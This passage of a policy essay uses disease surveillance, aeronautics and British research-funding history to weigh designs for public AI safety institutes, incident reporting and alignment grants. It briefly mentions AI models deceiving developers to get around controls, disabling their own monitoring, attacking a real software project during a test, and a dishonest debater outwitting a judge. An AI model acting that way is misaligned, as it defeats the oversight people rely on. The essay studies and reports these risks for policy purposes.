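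Vaccination began on 1 October, after a long dispute over who would pay if the vaccine hurt people. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after receiving it at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day. At that rate, of a million vaccinated, 100 to 120 would die within a day of vaccination by coincidence. The deaths in Pittsburgh had nothing to do with the vaccine, but the CDC would have been more convincing if it had published these figures before the campaign.

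The real side effect came to light in late November, when a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that usually starts in the legs and moves upwards. The doctor had just learned from an educational cassette that flu vaccination might cause it. Denton Peterson, who worked on the state's vaccination programme, phoned the CDC, where a surveillance physician showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature anyway and found earlier reports. Within a week Minnesota had three more cases, one fatal, and others turned up in Alabama and New Jersey.

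The CDC then surveyed neurologists in eleven states, and the government stopped the campaign on 16 December. By January, Guillain-Barré syndrome appeared to be about eleven times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The risk was still small, at about 1 in 105,000 for the syndrome and 1 in 2 million for death. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, so those rates imply roughly 400 cases and 20 deaths. That autumn, investigators found one human case of swine flu in the country that they could not trace directly to pigs.

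The next health secretary asked two Harvard professors, a political scientist and a physician, what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) identified seven faults. Specialists were too confident in theories based on little evidence, and the campaign suited aims that several of them already had. Health officials were eager to make their political superiors do the right thing. They made more decisions early on than they had to, and did not present the uncertainties in a way that would help anyone reconsider. Nobody questioned the science or the practical arrangements closely enough. The officials paid too little attention to the press and to their agencies' long-term credibility.

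The early commitment probably did the most damage. In March the government had to decide whether to make the vaccine, but it could have waited to decide whether to use it. Ford could have reconsidered in July, when he asked the top health official, Theodore Cooper, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability "unknown". Most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week, but nobody had given Ford a numerical estimate that could be revised down.

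Sencer lost his job over the affair. Thirty years later, he and Donald Millar, who had also worked on the campaign, still argued that officials should err towards overreaction when lives are at stake, and that the flu might have spread faster than officials could vaccinate people. By the cost-loss rule, this is a good argument for having made the vaccine, which was cheap compared with a pandemic, but a weaker one for still injecting healthy people in November, nine months after the Fort Dix outbreak.

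The monitoring worked better than the decision did. In about eleven weeks it found a side effect that no practical trial would have revealed. It succeeded partly because Peterson persisted when the CDC was not interested. The CDC was running the campaign, so the people receiving reports of side effects worked for the agency promoting the vaccine.

### Why most alarms are false

New York's health department later measured how many cases a reporting scheme can miss. During the 2009 flu vaccination campaign, it asked neurologists across the state, outside New York City, to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, and checked their reports against hospital records. Giambrone, Zansky and colleagues (2013), in *Guillain-Barré Syndrome Surveillance during National Influenza Vaccination Campaign, New York, USA, 2009*, found 81 cases in both sources, 10 only in the neurologists' reports and 49 only in the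 hospital records. If the two sources were independent, the number missing from both was about

10 × 49 / 81 ≈ 6

which makes 146 cases in all. The neurologists had reported 91 of them, or 62%. This share is the scheme's sensitivity.

If 10 million people receive a vaccine and 100 of them develop the syndrome, the base rate is 1 in 100,000. A scheme with the same sensitivity would pick up 62 of those cases. If doctors also mistake weakness or tingling with some other cause for the syndrome in one in every thousand of the other recipients, and report it, this false positive rate would produce about 10,000 false reports.

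| Reporting scheme | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 62 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Catches every real case | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Makes a tenth as many false reports | 62 | 1,000 | 5.8% |

With base rate b, sensitivity s and false positive rate f, the share of reports that are true is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, the share of flagged cases that are real depends mainly on f. The usual solution is to follow the first report with a better and more expensive check. If neurologists examined all 10,062 people in the first row, confirmed 95% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 1% of the others, they would be left with about 59 real cases and 100 false ones, few enough to investigate individually.

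Detecting rare misuse of AI poses the same problem. If one user in a million is trying to make a weapon, a monitor with the sensitivity and false positive rate in the first row would be right in about one of every 1,600 alarms. An institute that passed every alarm to the police would waste their time and harm many innocent people, so it would need investigators as well as software.

### One authorised test

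In early 2020 the CDC could not tell how far the coronavirus epidemic had spread. China published the virus's genetic sequence in January, and the CDC used it to design a test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, authorised the CDC's test on 4 February. It authorised no other test until 29 February, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the health department (HHS).

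The CDC sent its test kits to more than 100 laboratories. By 12 February, 26 public health laboratories had reported problems with them. The FDA assumed that dozens of others were testing patients, but on 21 February the CDC told it that only seven were. The CDC added that those seven and its own laboratories in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. That claim was hard to check, because a shortage of tests also keeps the number of confirmed cases low.

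The kits were supposed to give off light when they detected any of three short stretches of the virus's genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. Laboratories first had to try them on samples that contained no virus, and many of these lit up. CDC scientists later analyzed the products of the faulty reactions. *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found two causes. One was that a synthetic piece of viral material, made at the CDC at about the same time as the kits, had contaminated the N1 component and caused false positives in 2% of blank samples.

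N3's design was faulty. Two of its ingredients could stick to each other and produce light with no virus present. This happened in 97% of blank samples from the kit that scientists tested. In other batches the rate was 0.5 to 2%, and the scientists could not explain the difference. An FDA official who inspected the laboratories in February 2020 had concluded that the design was sound and blamed contamination alone. The later study is more convincing because it included sequencing of the material.

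The HHS Office of Inspector General (2023), in *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure*, examined how the CDC sent out faulty kits. The agency had given the work on the kits to a research laboratory with two or three scientists, an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000 and no procedures for making test kits. The lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. A second CDC laboratory, short of space and under pressure to work quickly, made the test ingredients and the synthetic viral material at the same time, which it normally avoided because of the risk of contamination. Staff used about four different versions of the quality checks, and the CDC shipped the kits before the checks were complete.

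Accounts differ on what the CDC knew before it shipped the kits. According to an internal review cited by the inspector general, a discrepancy was discovered after the kits had shipped. KQED's *CDC Report*, an NPR story about an unreleased review, reports that laboratory officials knew of a high failure rate and sent the kits anyway.

Other laboratories could have filled some of the gap. Hospitals and universities often develop their own tests, but in this emergency the FDA wanted them to get authorisation first. Many did not know that they could apply, and few could obtain the virus samples they needed to do so. On 24 February the public health laboratories' association asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. Five days later, the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to start testing before they applied for authorisation. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had told the FDA that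 they would do this. Private manufacturers were also making the CDC's test, and released more than a million tests in the first week of March.

Removing the rules altogether would not have been a good solution. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell Covid antibody tests, which show past infection, without its review. By the end of April 164 of these tests were on sale, some of poor quality, and the FDA tightened the policy in May.

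A mistake in the first batch of a new test is not surprising, and the CDC had a working version within two months after the virus's sequence was published. The country lost weeks to the mistake because federal officials had no fallback plan and had allowed only one supplier. A government that relies on one AI institute takes a similar risk, which it could reduce by clearing two or three other laboratories in advance to test models and see dangerous material. These laboratories should not all run their tests on AISI's Inspect, for the same reason that Los Alamos and Livermore use different programs.

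### Who has to report an AI incident

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 73 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. One aim, according to the European Commission, is to detect risks early. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, explains that a provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that would hide the cause.

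This duty will have little effect for some time. A regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into products such as machinery to August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It did not postpone the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. For frontier models, the most important provision is Article 55. It separately requires these companies to report serious incidents if their models pose systemic risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

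The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, but a 2025 California law requires developers of frontier models to report events such as a loss of control that injures someone. They must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York followed with a law that requires reports within 72 hours.

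| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities, which inform the Commission | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
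| California, frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in immediate danger |

Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents either, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained. Other laws cover some incidents. A company that leaks personal data usually has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner, and makers of medical devices must report serious failures to the medicines regulator. The prime minister wants developers everywhere to report incidents quickly, but so far this is a proposal for the G20. A duty should probably cover testers too, since a model attacked a real software project during one of AISI's tests in July 2026.

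These rules differ from disease surveillance in how much evidence triggers a report and in who looks for the pattern. Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when a provider has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Peterson's first case in Minnesota would probably not have met that standard. Doctors report certain diseases on suspicion, and the agency looks for the pattern, because one doctor or one company rarely sees enough cases to find it.

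The reports also tend to go to offices that are not equipped to investigate them. California's go to the state's emergency office, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. In Europe, the amended act requires each member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority (text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026), so reports about one product could go first to many different offices. The AI Office, which has technical staff, is the closest equivalent to the CDC. AISI and CAISI know more about frontier models than most of these bodies, but no law requires that the reports be sent to them.

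### The National AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will look for dangerous diseases rather than faulty models, so it could detect attacks that incident reports would not cover. An attacker who used an open-weight model would leave no record with any company, but a good detection system might still find the resulting outbreak early. The system would work equally well for a natural epidemic. It would not reveal whether a model had helped, so someone would still have to investigate that with the police and the developers.

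The lab's model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic make it look larger than it is. They are worth up to £200 million, twice its public funding, but they pay only for the use of the two companies' models, not for biologists or laboratory equipment. They also probably cost the companies less than their face value. The lab should make sure it can switch to other models so that it doesn't repeat the mistake of relying on too few suppliers.

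### Who holds the records

The main objection to a CDC for AI is that the evidence belongs to companies. Anthropic and OpenAI can see how people use their models, while a government institute sees only what the companies choose to publish or share. Users' conversations are also private, and a state agency that could read them all would itself be dangerous.

Doctors once held nearly all the evidence about infectious disease, and many of them objected on similar grounds when governments asked for it. In 1889 Parliament required doctors in London to notify local officials of diseases such as smallpox and cholera, and allowed other districts to adopt the same rule. Ten years later it extended the duty to all of England and Wales. Doctors received a small fee for each report, and officials needed only the patient's name, address and disease, not a full medical history.

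An AI law could be similarly narrow. It could require companies to report particular events, such as a serious attempt to make a pathogen or a model that disabled its own monitoring, but not ordinary conversations. Companies would also need to report how many people use each model and roughly what for. The CDC could tell that Guillain-Barré syndrome was eleven times as common after vaccination only because it knew how many people had received the vaccine. Similarly, if one model has a hundred incidents and another has ten, but the first has a hundred times as many users, its incident rate per user is a tenth of the other's.

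Unlike the doctors who reported polio in 1955, who had no stake in Cutter's vaccine, AI developers would be reporting on their own products. An institute would therefore need other sources, such as hospitals, banks, victims of cyber-attacks and the developers' employees. It would help if more than one public body received the reports, because public bodies also have reasons to keep quiet, as Britain's experience with BSE ("mad cow disease") and recent political pressure on the CDC suggest.

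Misuse of open-weight models is harder to track because often nobody holds the records. A company that runs such a model for customers could have a duty to report misuse, but a criminal who runs one at home won't report it. An institute would have to start from the victims and work backward, as Langmuir's staff did when they traced the children's illness to the vaccine.

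## Inventing safety methods in-house or paying others

Tests, forecasts and investigations can show that an AI system is dangerous, but someone still has to invent safeguards. Developers already do much of this work, and people who want the state to contribute disagree about how. Some want a public laboratory whose own scientists invent safety methods and give them to everyone. Others want the government to define the problems and pay universities, charities and companies to solve them.

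Governments have tried both doing research in-house and paying others to do it. An American aeronautics laboratory showed the strengths of in-house research in the 1920s and its weaknesses later. Britain reorganised its government science around buying research in the 1970s, and its scientists had predicted some of the problems that followed.

### The engine cowling of 1928

Congress created the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915, when European aircraft were well ahead of American ones, and gave it $5,000 a year. The committee soon had its own laboratory at Langley Field, Virginia, where staff built wind tunnels that few manufacturers could have afforded.

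One of these tunnels solved a problem with scale models. Air flows around a small wing in the same pattern as around a large one only if both have the same Reynolds number,

Re = ρVL/μ

where ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L the distance from the front of the wing to the back, and μ the air's viscosity. At the same speed, a model one-twentieth the size of the real wing has one-twentieth the Reynolds number, so its measured drag can mislead. The Langley staff put the whole tunnel inside a steel tank and raised the pressure to about 20 atmospheres. This made the air 20 times as dense but hardly changed its viscosity, so the numbers matched. They tested whole families of wing shapes this way and published a catalogue for designers to choose from.

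A second tunnel, finished in 1927, was 20 feet across and could hold a real engine on a real fuselage. Many American aircraft had engines whose cylinders stuck out into the wind, which cooled them but caused a lot of drag. The Navy and some manufacturers had asked whether a cover, called a cowling, would help. Fred Weick's team tried ten arrangements on a Wright Whirlwind engine, from fully exposed to fully enclosed, and measured drag and cylinder temperature each time. The full cowling reduced drag the most, but at first it overheated the engine, so the team reshaped the openings and guided the air inside until the engine stayed cool.

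In 1928 the laboratory put the cowling on an Army training aircraft, a Curtiss Hawk, and its top speed rose from 118 to 137 miles per hour. The power an aircraft needs at high speed is roughly proportional to its drag coefficient times the cube of its speed. With the same engine power, the drag coefficient must therefore have fallen to about

(118/137)³ ≈ 0.64

of its earlier value, a cut of more than a third. The committee published the results that year, and manufacturers quickly adopted the design. They might not have waited long without it, since Hubert Townend at Britain's National Physical Laboratory developed a simpler ring for the same purpose at about the same time.

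Open publication also helped rivals. Germany's Focke-Wulf 190 fighter used wing sections that the committee had published. This would matter less for most AI safety methods, because a country also benefits if its rivals' AI systems are safe.

### The jet engine

In 1923 the committee published a study of jet propulsion by Edgar Buckingham of the Bureau of Standards. Buckingham calculated that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as an engine with a propeller. His conclusion was reasonable for the speeds and materials of the time, but the committee did not set up a jet propulsion group until March 1941. A German jet had flown in 1939, and a British jet with Frank Whittle's engine flew two months after the group began. The US Army then chose General Electric to build an American version.

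Historians, including Alex Roland in *Model Research* (1985), give several explanations. The committee specialised in aerodynamics and left engines largely to manufacturers and the Bureau of Standards. The armed services and aircraft companies, whose requests shaped its programme, wanted improvements to the aircraft they already had. Its staff were mostly engineers who refined designs by careful testing, and it had few theorists to ask what would happen when propellers reached their limits. Having excellent wind tunnels probably also led the staff to look for problems they could solve with them.

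A government AI laboratory could follow the same pattern. If companies and ministries ask for better defences against jailbreaks, it may well produce them and win praise, but nobody would be asking it whether a different way of building AI would be safer from the start.

### Proposals for a public AI laboratory

In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, proposed a British laboratory called Sentinel. Its staff would study and test ways to make advanced AI safe, and it could later become the technical "brain" of a British regulator and an international one. The institute reasoned that nobody yet knew how to control such systems, so a regulator would need to do research before it could know what to require. Five months later ministers opened AISI to do research, but they did not attach it to a regulator.

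A later American plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, recommends a contractor-operated laboratory sponsored by the Department of Commerce. Its scientists would develop ways to evaluate models, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, and work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), robustness and control. They would mostly experiment on models that others had trained, because training one on an industrial scale can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

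The department could start with a few dozen staff and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the Federation of American Scientists points to the Software Engineering Institute, a centre of the same type with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up. The department would set the objectives and leave the methods to the laboratory, as happens at the weapons laboratories.

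The laboratory would also support export promotion and export controls, so the same scientists would look for flaws in American models and help sell them abroad. NACA also served an industry, but faster aircraft benefited every company that made them, while a report that a leading model is unsafe hurts the company that sells it.

An alternative is to enlarge CAISI itself. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* summarises a plan for a "CAISI+" with its own high-security computers. CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* goes much further. It would compel companies to work together on safety research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities. It would also provide places where outside scientists could study the insides of large models.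 These would resemble Langley's tunnels more than anything else in these plans.

### A wind tunnel without a Reynolds number

Langley's engineers knew they had to match the Reynolds number for a model wing to behave like a real one. AI researchers have no equivalent measure for predicting when a small or weak AI model will behave like a much more capable one.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, described three ways to study the safety of AI systems that don't exist yet in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Companies mostly experiment on their most capable models, which are still weaker than the ones that worry Irving. Researchers can also design a small experiment to reproduce a problem they expect later, or describe a future system mathematically and work out whether a safety method would hold.

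Small experiments can be useful for testing safety methods. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge decides who is right. Its proponents hope that honest arguments will win because the other side can expose a lie. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested this by having two people argue about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it. Barnes found several tricks that let the dishonest side win, and changed the rules to stop them, but one still worked. The dishonest debater gave an argument so long and complicated that the opponent suspected a flaw but could not find it, and then asked why the opponent could not point to the flaw if there was one.

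According to Irving, nobody has a good solution to this problem. The experiment did not need a frontier model, so a public laboratory could have run it without any company's permission.

### Rothschild's customer and contractor

Victor Rothschild, a zoologist who had run research at Shell, headed the British government's internal think tank in 1971. That November he proposed a rule for all government research with a practical aim. A department, as the customer, would say what it wanted and pay for it, and a laboratory or university, as the contractor, would do the work if it could. Rothschild argued that even distinguished scientists were less qualified to judge the nation's needs than the people responsible for meeting them. The rule would not cover basic research, and contractors could add about 10% to their charges to fund research they chose themselves.

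Many scientists objected that a customer without expertise cannot buy research well. An official commissioning research on a disease, for example, may be unable to tell a promising proposal from a hopeless one, or to see that a different question would be more useful. To address this, Rothschild proposed giving each department a chief scientist with staff. Ministers accepted most of his plan in 1972 and moved roughly £20 million a year, in stages, from three research councils to the departments.

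The clearest test was the health department, which received part of the Medical Research Council's budget to commission medical research. It had trouble specifying research that the council wasn't already doing, and in 1981 it gave the money back. The scientists had been right in that case, although departments with more in-house technical staff, such as defence, had bought research for decades.

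Once ministers thought of government laboratories as contractors, they had less reason to own them, although Rothschild had not proposed selling them. From the late 1980s, ministers turned many laboratories into agencies that had to earn more of their income, and in 1996 and 1997 they sold several, including the Laboratory of the Government Chemist, the Transport Research Laboratory and the Building Research Establishment.

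The Forensic Science Service began charging police forces for its work in the early 1990s and helped create the world's first national DNA database in 1995. Police forces then moved work to cheaper private companies or did it themselves, and by 2010 the service was losing about £2 million a month. Ministers closed it in 2012. Each force had paid for tests on its own cases, and none had much reason to pay for new methods that would help the others. AI companies and government departments might treat a laboratory that relied on testing fees the same way.

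In 2001, the Ministry of Defence compromised by splitting its research agency. Most of the staff went to a company, QinetiQ, which the government later sold. About a quarter stayed in government as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, partly to do work too sensitive to sell and partly so that the ministry could still judge what it was buying. British officials call this being an "intelligent customer".

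### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund of just over £15 million (about $20 million) to pay others for alignment research. The fund was small by government standards but large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of alignment research, had spent about $12 million on it the year before.

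The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for work on both alignment and control in *Our priority research areas*. This is much like the role Rothschild gave the customer, which is to state its needs, though AISI states them very broadly.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 it announced 60 winners, about one in 13 applicants. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, so the average grant was about £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund also offered computing and advice from AISI's own alignment researchers.

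Besides AISI, the funders included British research agencies, the Canadian and Australian institutes, several charities, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Partners could also support researchers in their own countries. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that a Canadian programme funded four projects at up to $165,000 a year each.

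Three of the projects show how much the work varies:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its developers train the checker to have as little drive to act as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One of their questions is how to use the fact that engineers can make an AI system forget things, which employers cannot do with people.
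- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Engineers can't predict which of many possible solutions current algorithms will settle on. The Stanford method should reach each solution with a known probability, and the team will test whether this lets them steer training towards safer ones.

A ministry would probably not have thought of any of these ideas, which supports asking outsiders an open question. AISI would also have needed several new departments to do all of this itself.

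Results are only beginning to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026, acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It is about attempts to instil good behaviour partway through a model's training, before the final tuning. One paper seven months after the awards is little evidence of whether the fund was a good investment, particularly for the more theoretical projects.

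The fund's future is a more immediate concern. In February AISI said that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August it said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving had meanwhile left to co-found Resolution, a non-profit that works on alignment, and others from AISI's alignment team went too. The departures could plausibly explain the change of plan, but so could money or a change in priorities. AISI has kept an alignment group, and in October its *Current openings at AI Security Institute* advertised for someone to lead part of the group's work.

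### Whether the buyer has to be a practitioner

Supporters of in-house research and supporters of grants disagree about whether the people who choose proposals must also do research themselves. Hardly anyone on either side thinks AISI could employ every useful mathematician, or that officials with no technical knowledge should choose among 800 proposals.

Applicants to AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project, work on their full proposals with a "research sponsor" from AISI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. American rules require less involvement. An agency can create a contractor-operated centre only if the government has enough expertise to judge its work. Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan, CAISI would supply that expertise, so the new laboratory would add to the government's own experts rather than replace them.

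The health department's experience supports the requirement, but Whittle's shows its limits. In 1929 the Air Ministry sent Whittle, a young Air Force officer, to A. A. Griffith, who probably knew as much about gas turbines as anyone in Britain. Griffith, who was working on a different design, found a mistake in Whittle's calculations and was discouraging, and the ministry declined to support the engine. Whittle let the patent lapse in 1935 because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee, and private investors paid for the first engine. A practitioner can judge details that an official would miss, but may also be too attached to a rival approach, so AISI's use of outside reviewers as well as its own staff was a sensible precaution.

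Cavanaugh and Camilleri object that grant-making uses up scarce technical staff. If two people had spent an hour each on every one of the 800 applications, they would have used 1,600 hours, roughly one person's working year. Helping the shortlisted applicants and supervising 60 projects might take several more years of staff time. At £100,000 a year for each researcher, including overheads, £27 million pays for 270 years of research. Even if AISI's staff are several times as productive as the people they fund, the grants appear to produce much more research than the staff could have done in the time spent on them.

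This arrangement works only while AISI has staff who can do the judging. If a few of them left, both its own research and its grants could suffer, so an institute should spread the judging beyond its alignment team or bring in academics on loan.

The Challenge Fund normally pays grants monthly in arrears, provided that the researchers report on agreed milestones. These terms are reasonable for building a test or a safeguard, but they would be poorly suited to a search for new mathematics, where a team may learn something important by discovering that its approach is impossible and still miss its milestone.

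### Whether developers would do the work anyway

If AI companies already have enough reason to invent safety methods, the state can leave the job to them. Their record is better than critics sometimes suggest. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This became a standard way to make models behave acceptably. Irving and colleagues at OpenAI also proposed AI debate.

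Human feedback also made chatbots much more pleasant to use, so companies had a commercial reason to perfect it, as they do to fix anything customers notice. Irving argues that the incentive is weaker for problems that will appear only in more capable systems. When a mistake in improving a model's abilities makes it perform badly, engineers correct it, but a mistake in alignment can leave a model that performs very well and behaves badly only in circumstances nobody tested.

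Irving gives an example from DeepMind in about 2022. A team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did so fairly well. They then trained it to write poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems. The team could see this failure and fix it, but they might not have been able to if the model had known far more than they did about the new domain.

Companies disagree with Irving about how likely this is, and many of their researchers expect good behaviour to carry over as models improve. But even the optimists seem to accept that they are neglecting some kinds of research. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies now say they want more theoretical work on alignment but are "still not doing it". OpenAI partly conceded the point when it explained its grant to outsiders, saying that today's main methods might not scale, so someone should support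 research that would matter if they did not (Business Today, 2026).

Irving now runs an organisation that competes for such money, so he has an interest in saying that companies do too little. His account also fits the history of the jet engine. American manufacturers had strong reasons to improve their piston engines, and did, but those reasons did not lead them to look for a replacement. The state can therefore probably leave most work on current safeguards to companies and check the results. It has a stronger case for funding research that would help every developer but has no customer yet. AI agents can now do some alignment research, which may make it cheaper for companies, but someone will still have to choose the neglected questions.

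### An endowed institute outside government

Private funding has grown faster than government funding. Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. That is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Resolution pays well above what universities and most charities offer, though it does not match the share awards at leading AI companies. Another new non-profit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), wants to define exactly what "safe" means and then build systems that provably meet the definition, as cryptographers did for secrecy.

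Charities that check on AI companies can hire quickly and ignore ministers, but they depend on donors. Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (September 2026) that the next wave of charitable money for the field depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. These charities could therefore lose funding when the companies they check do badly. That is an odd way to fund independent research, though it need not influence any particular finding.

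Scott Wallsten, an economist who runs the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, is sceptical of both governments and ordinary donors. His *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026) proposes an institute of about 14 scholars, away from any capital city, with a budget of $12 million a year. The money would come from an endowment that the donor could never take back. At a typical withdrawal rate of 4 to 5% a year, the endowment would need to be between $240 million and $300 million.

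Wallsten thinks new government bodies are too easy for the next administration to dismantle, and old ones too hard to reform or close. Universities can also close institutes, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although the institute was influential and could still raise money. Wallsten is right that the US AI Safety Institute lost much of its original purpose, but his claim that something similar happened to Britain's is hard to reconcile with its larger budget and its continuing work on loss of control.

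A better argument is that institutions drift towards work they can measure. Wallsten thinks AI safety institutes test models because testing produces results they can report. NACA's wind tunnels are an example from aeronautics.

The endowed institute's scholars would not invent safety methods but would study whether companies' safety policies restrain them, how competition between developers affects risk, and which international agreements could be verified. They would also ask whether AI development needs governing at all. Wallsten models the institute on RAND, the American research organisation whose staff worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence without designing any bombs. He admits that RAND also made serious mistakes about Vietnam and had little democratic oversight. As a safeguard, he proposes that outsiders review the new institute and that its founders redesign or close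 it if its work has informed no decisions after five years.

Because these scholars would not need access to companies' models, no company could punish them by withdrawing it. They could criticise AISI and OpenAI equally freely. But they would have to rely on AISI, CAISI or the companies for facts about what the models can do, so the proposal works best as an addition to a government institute. The same legal arrangement could support a small group of alignment theorists, who mainly need time and security. It would suit experimental work less well, because $12 million a year would fund little research if it had to cover computing as well as salaries.

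## Whether a public body can report unwelcome findings

A government AI institute may test models, forecast progress, investigate incidents or pay for research, but this work is of little use if the institute can't report results that powerful people dislike. Ministers can dismiss its director. Its parent department may want the AI industry to grow, and the intelligence agencies that help with its secret work have their own aims. Companies that pay for tests or supply the models can stop. Older public bodies faced all of these pressures.

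### A battery additive and a director's job

In 1953 the US commerce secretary forced out the head of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, over a car battery additive. Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, sold the powder as AD-X2 and claimed that it could revive dead batteries. The Bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's own history of the laboratory, the Bureau's chemists found that AD-X2 was mainly a mixture of Epsom and Glauber's salts and had no measurable effect on battery performance.

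Ritchie had many satisfied customers, and senators asked how they could all be wrong. Allen Astin, the Bureau's director, replied that to test the powder, a fleet owner would have to treat half the batteries, use all the vehicles in much the same way and compare the two halves. None of the customers had done this. The packet also included advice that would have helped without the powder, such as cleaning the battery's terminals and charging it slowly.

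Ritchie's allies on the staff of a Senate committee arranged tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In December 1952 the committee put out a press release in which its consultant said that the results completely supported the manufacturer. The release omitted a comment by one of the MIT professors, who could not connect the effects with any benefit in normal use. When the Bureau repeated the work, it confirmed one of the eight effects, which was that treated batteries in very weak acid produced smaller bubbles as they charged.

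A new administration took office the next month. On 24 February 1953 the Post Office, which had relied on the Bureau's tests, stopped Ritchie's mail as fraudulent. It suspended the order three days later at the request of Sinclair Weeks, the new commerce secretary. Weeks's deputy, Craig Sheaffer, then forbade the Bureau to send out any information on battery additives. A department official told the Bureau to burn its circular, but staff managed to have the copies locked away instead. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin to resign. Weeks told senators that the Bureau had not been objective enough, because it ignored "the play of the market place".

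As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, and the head of its weapons work warned that this could set back the country's guided missiles. Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, but its president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks gave way on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect. He later asked the Bureau's Visiting Committee, a panel of outsiders set up under the Bureau's founding law, to suggest a new director. The committee, which included Bronk, unanimously suggested Astin, and Weeks reinstated him in August.

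Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the Academy's reviewers called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was without merit. But Ritchie stayed in business. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order before the reviewers had finished, and in 1956 the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its case against him, after its examiner gave customers' testimony as much weight as the laboratory evidence. Nobody seems to have lifted the ban on the Bureau's circular.

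Astin kept his job and his reputation, but the Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products, so the public lost the kind of test that had caused the dispute. An AI institute could retreat in the same way without anyone ordering it to, by publishing papers on methods and saying less about particular models.

Weeks was a Republican, but the problem also arose under Democrats. In December 1945 an earlier director wrote to two magazines that a popular waterproof paint was no better than its rivals. Georgia's governor complained on behalf of people who hoped to sell the paint, and the Democratic commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, retracted the letter the next year.

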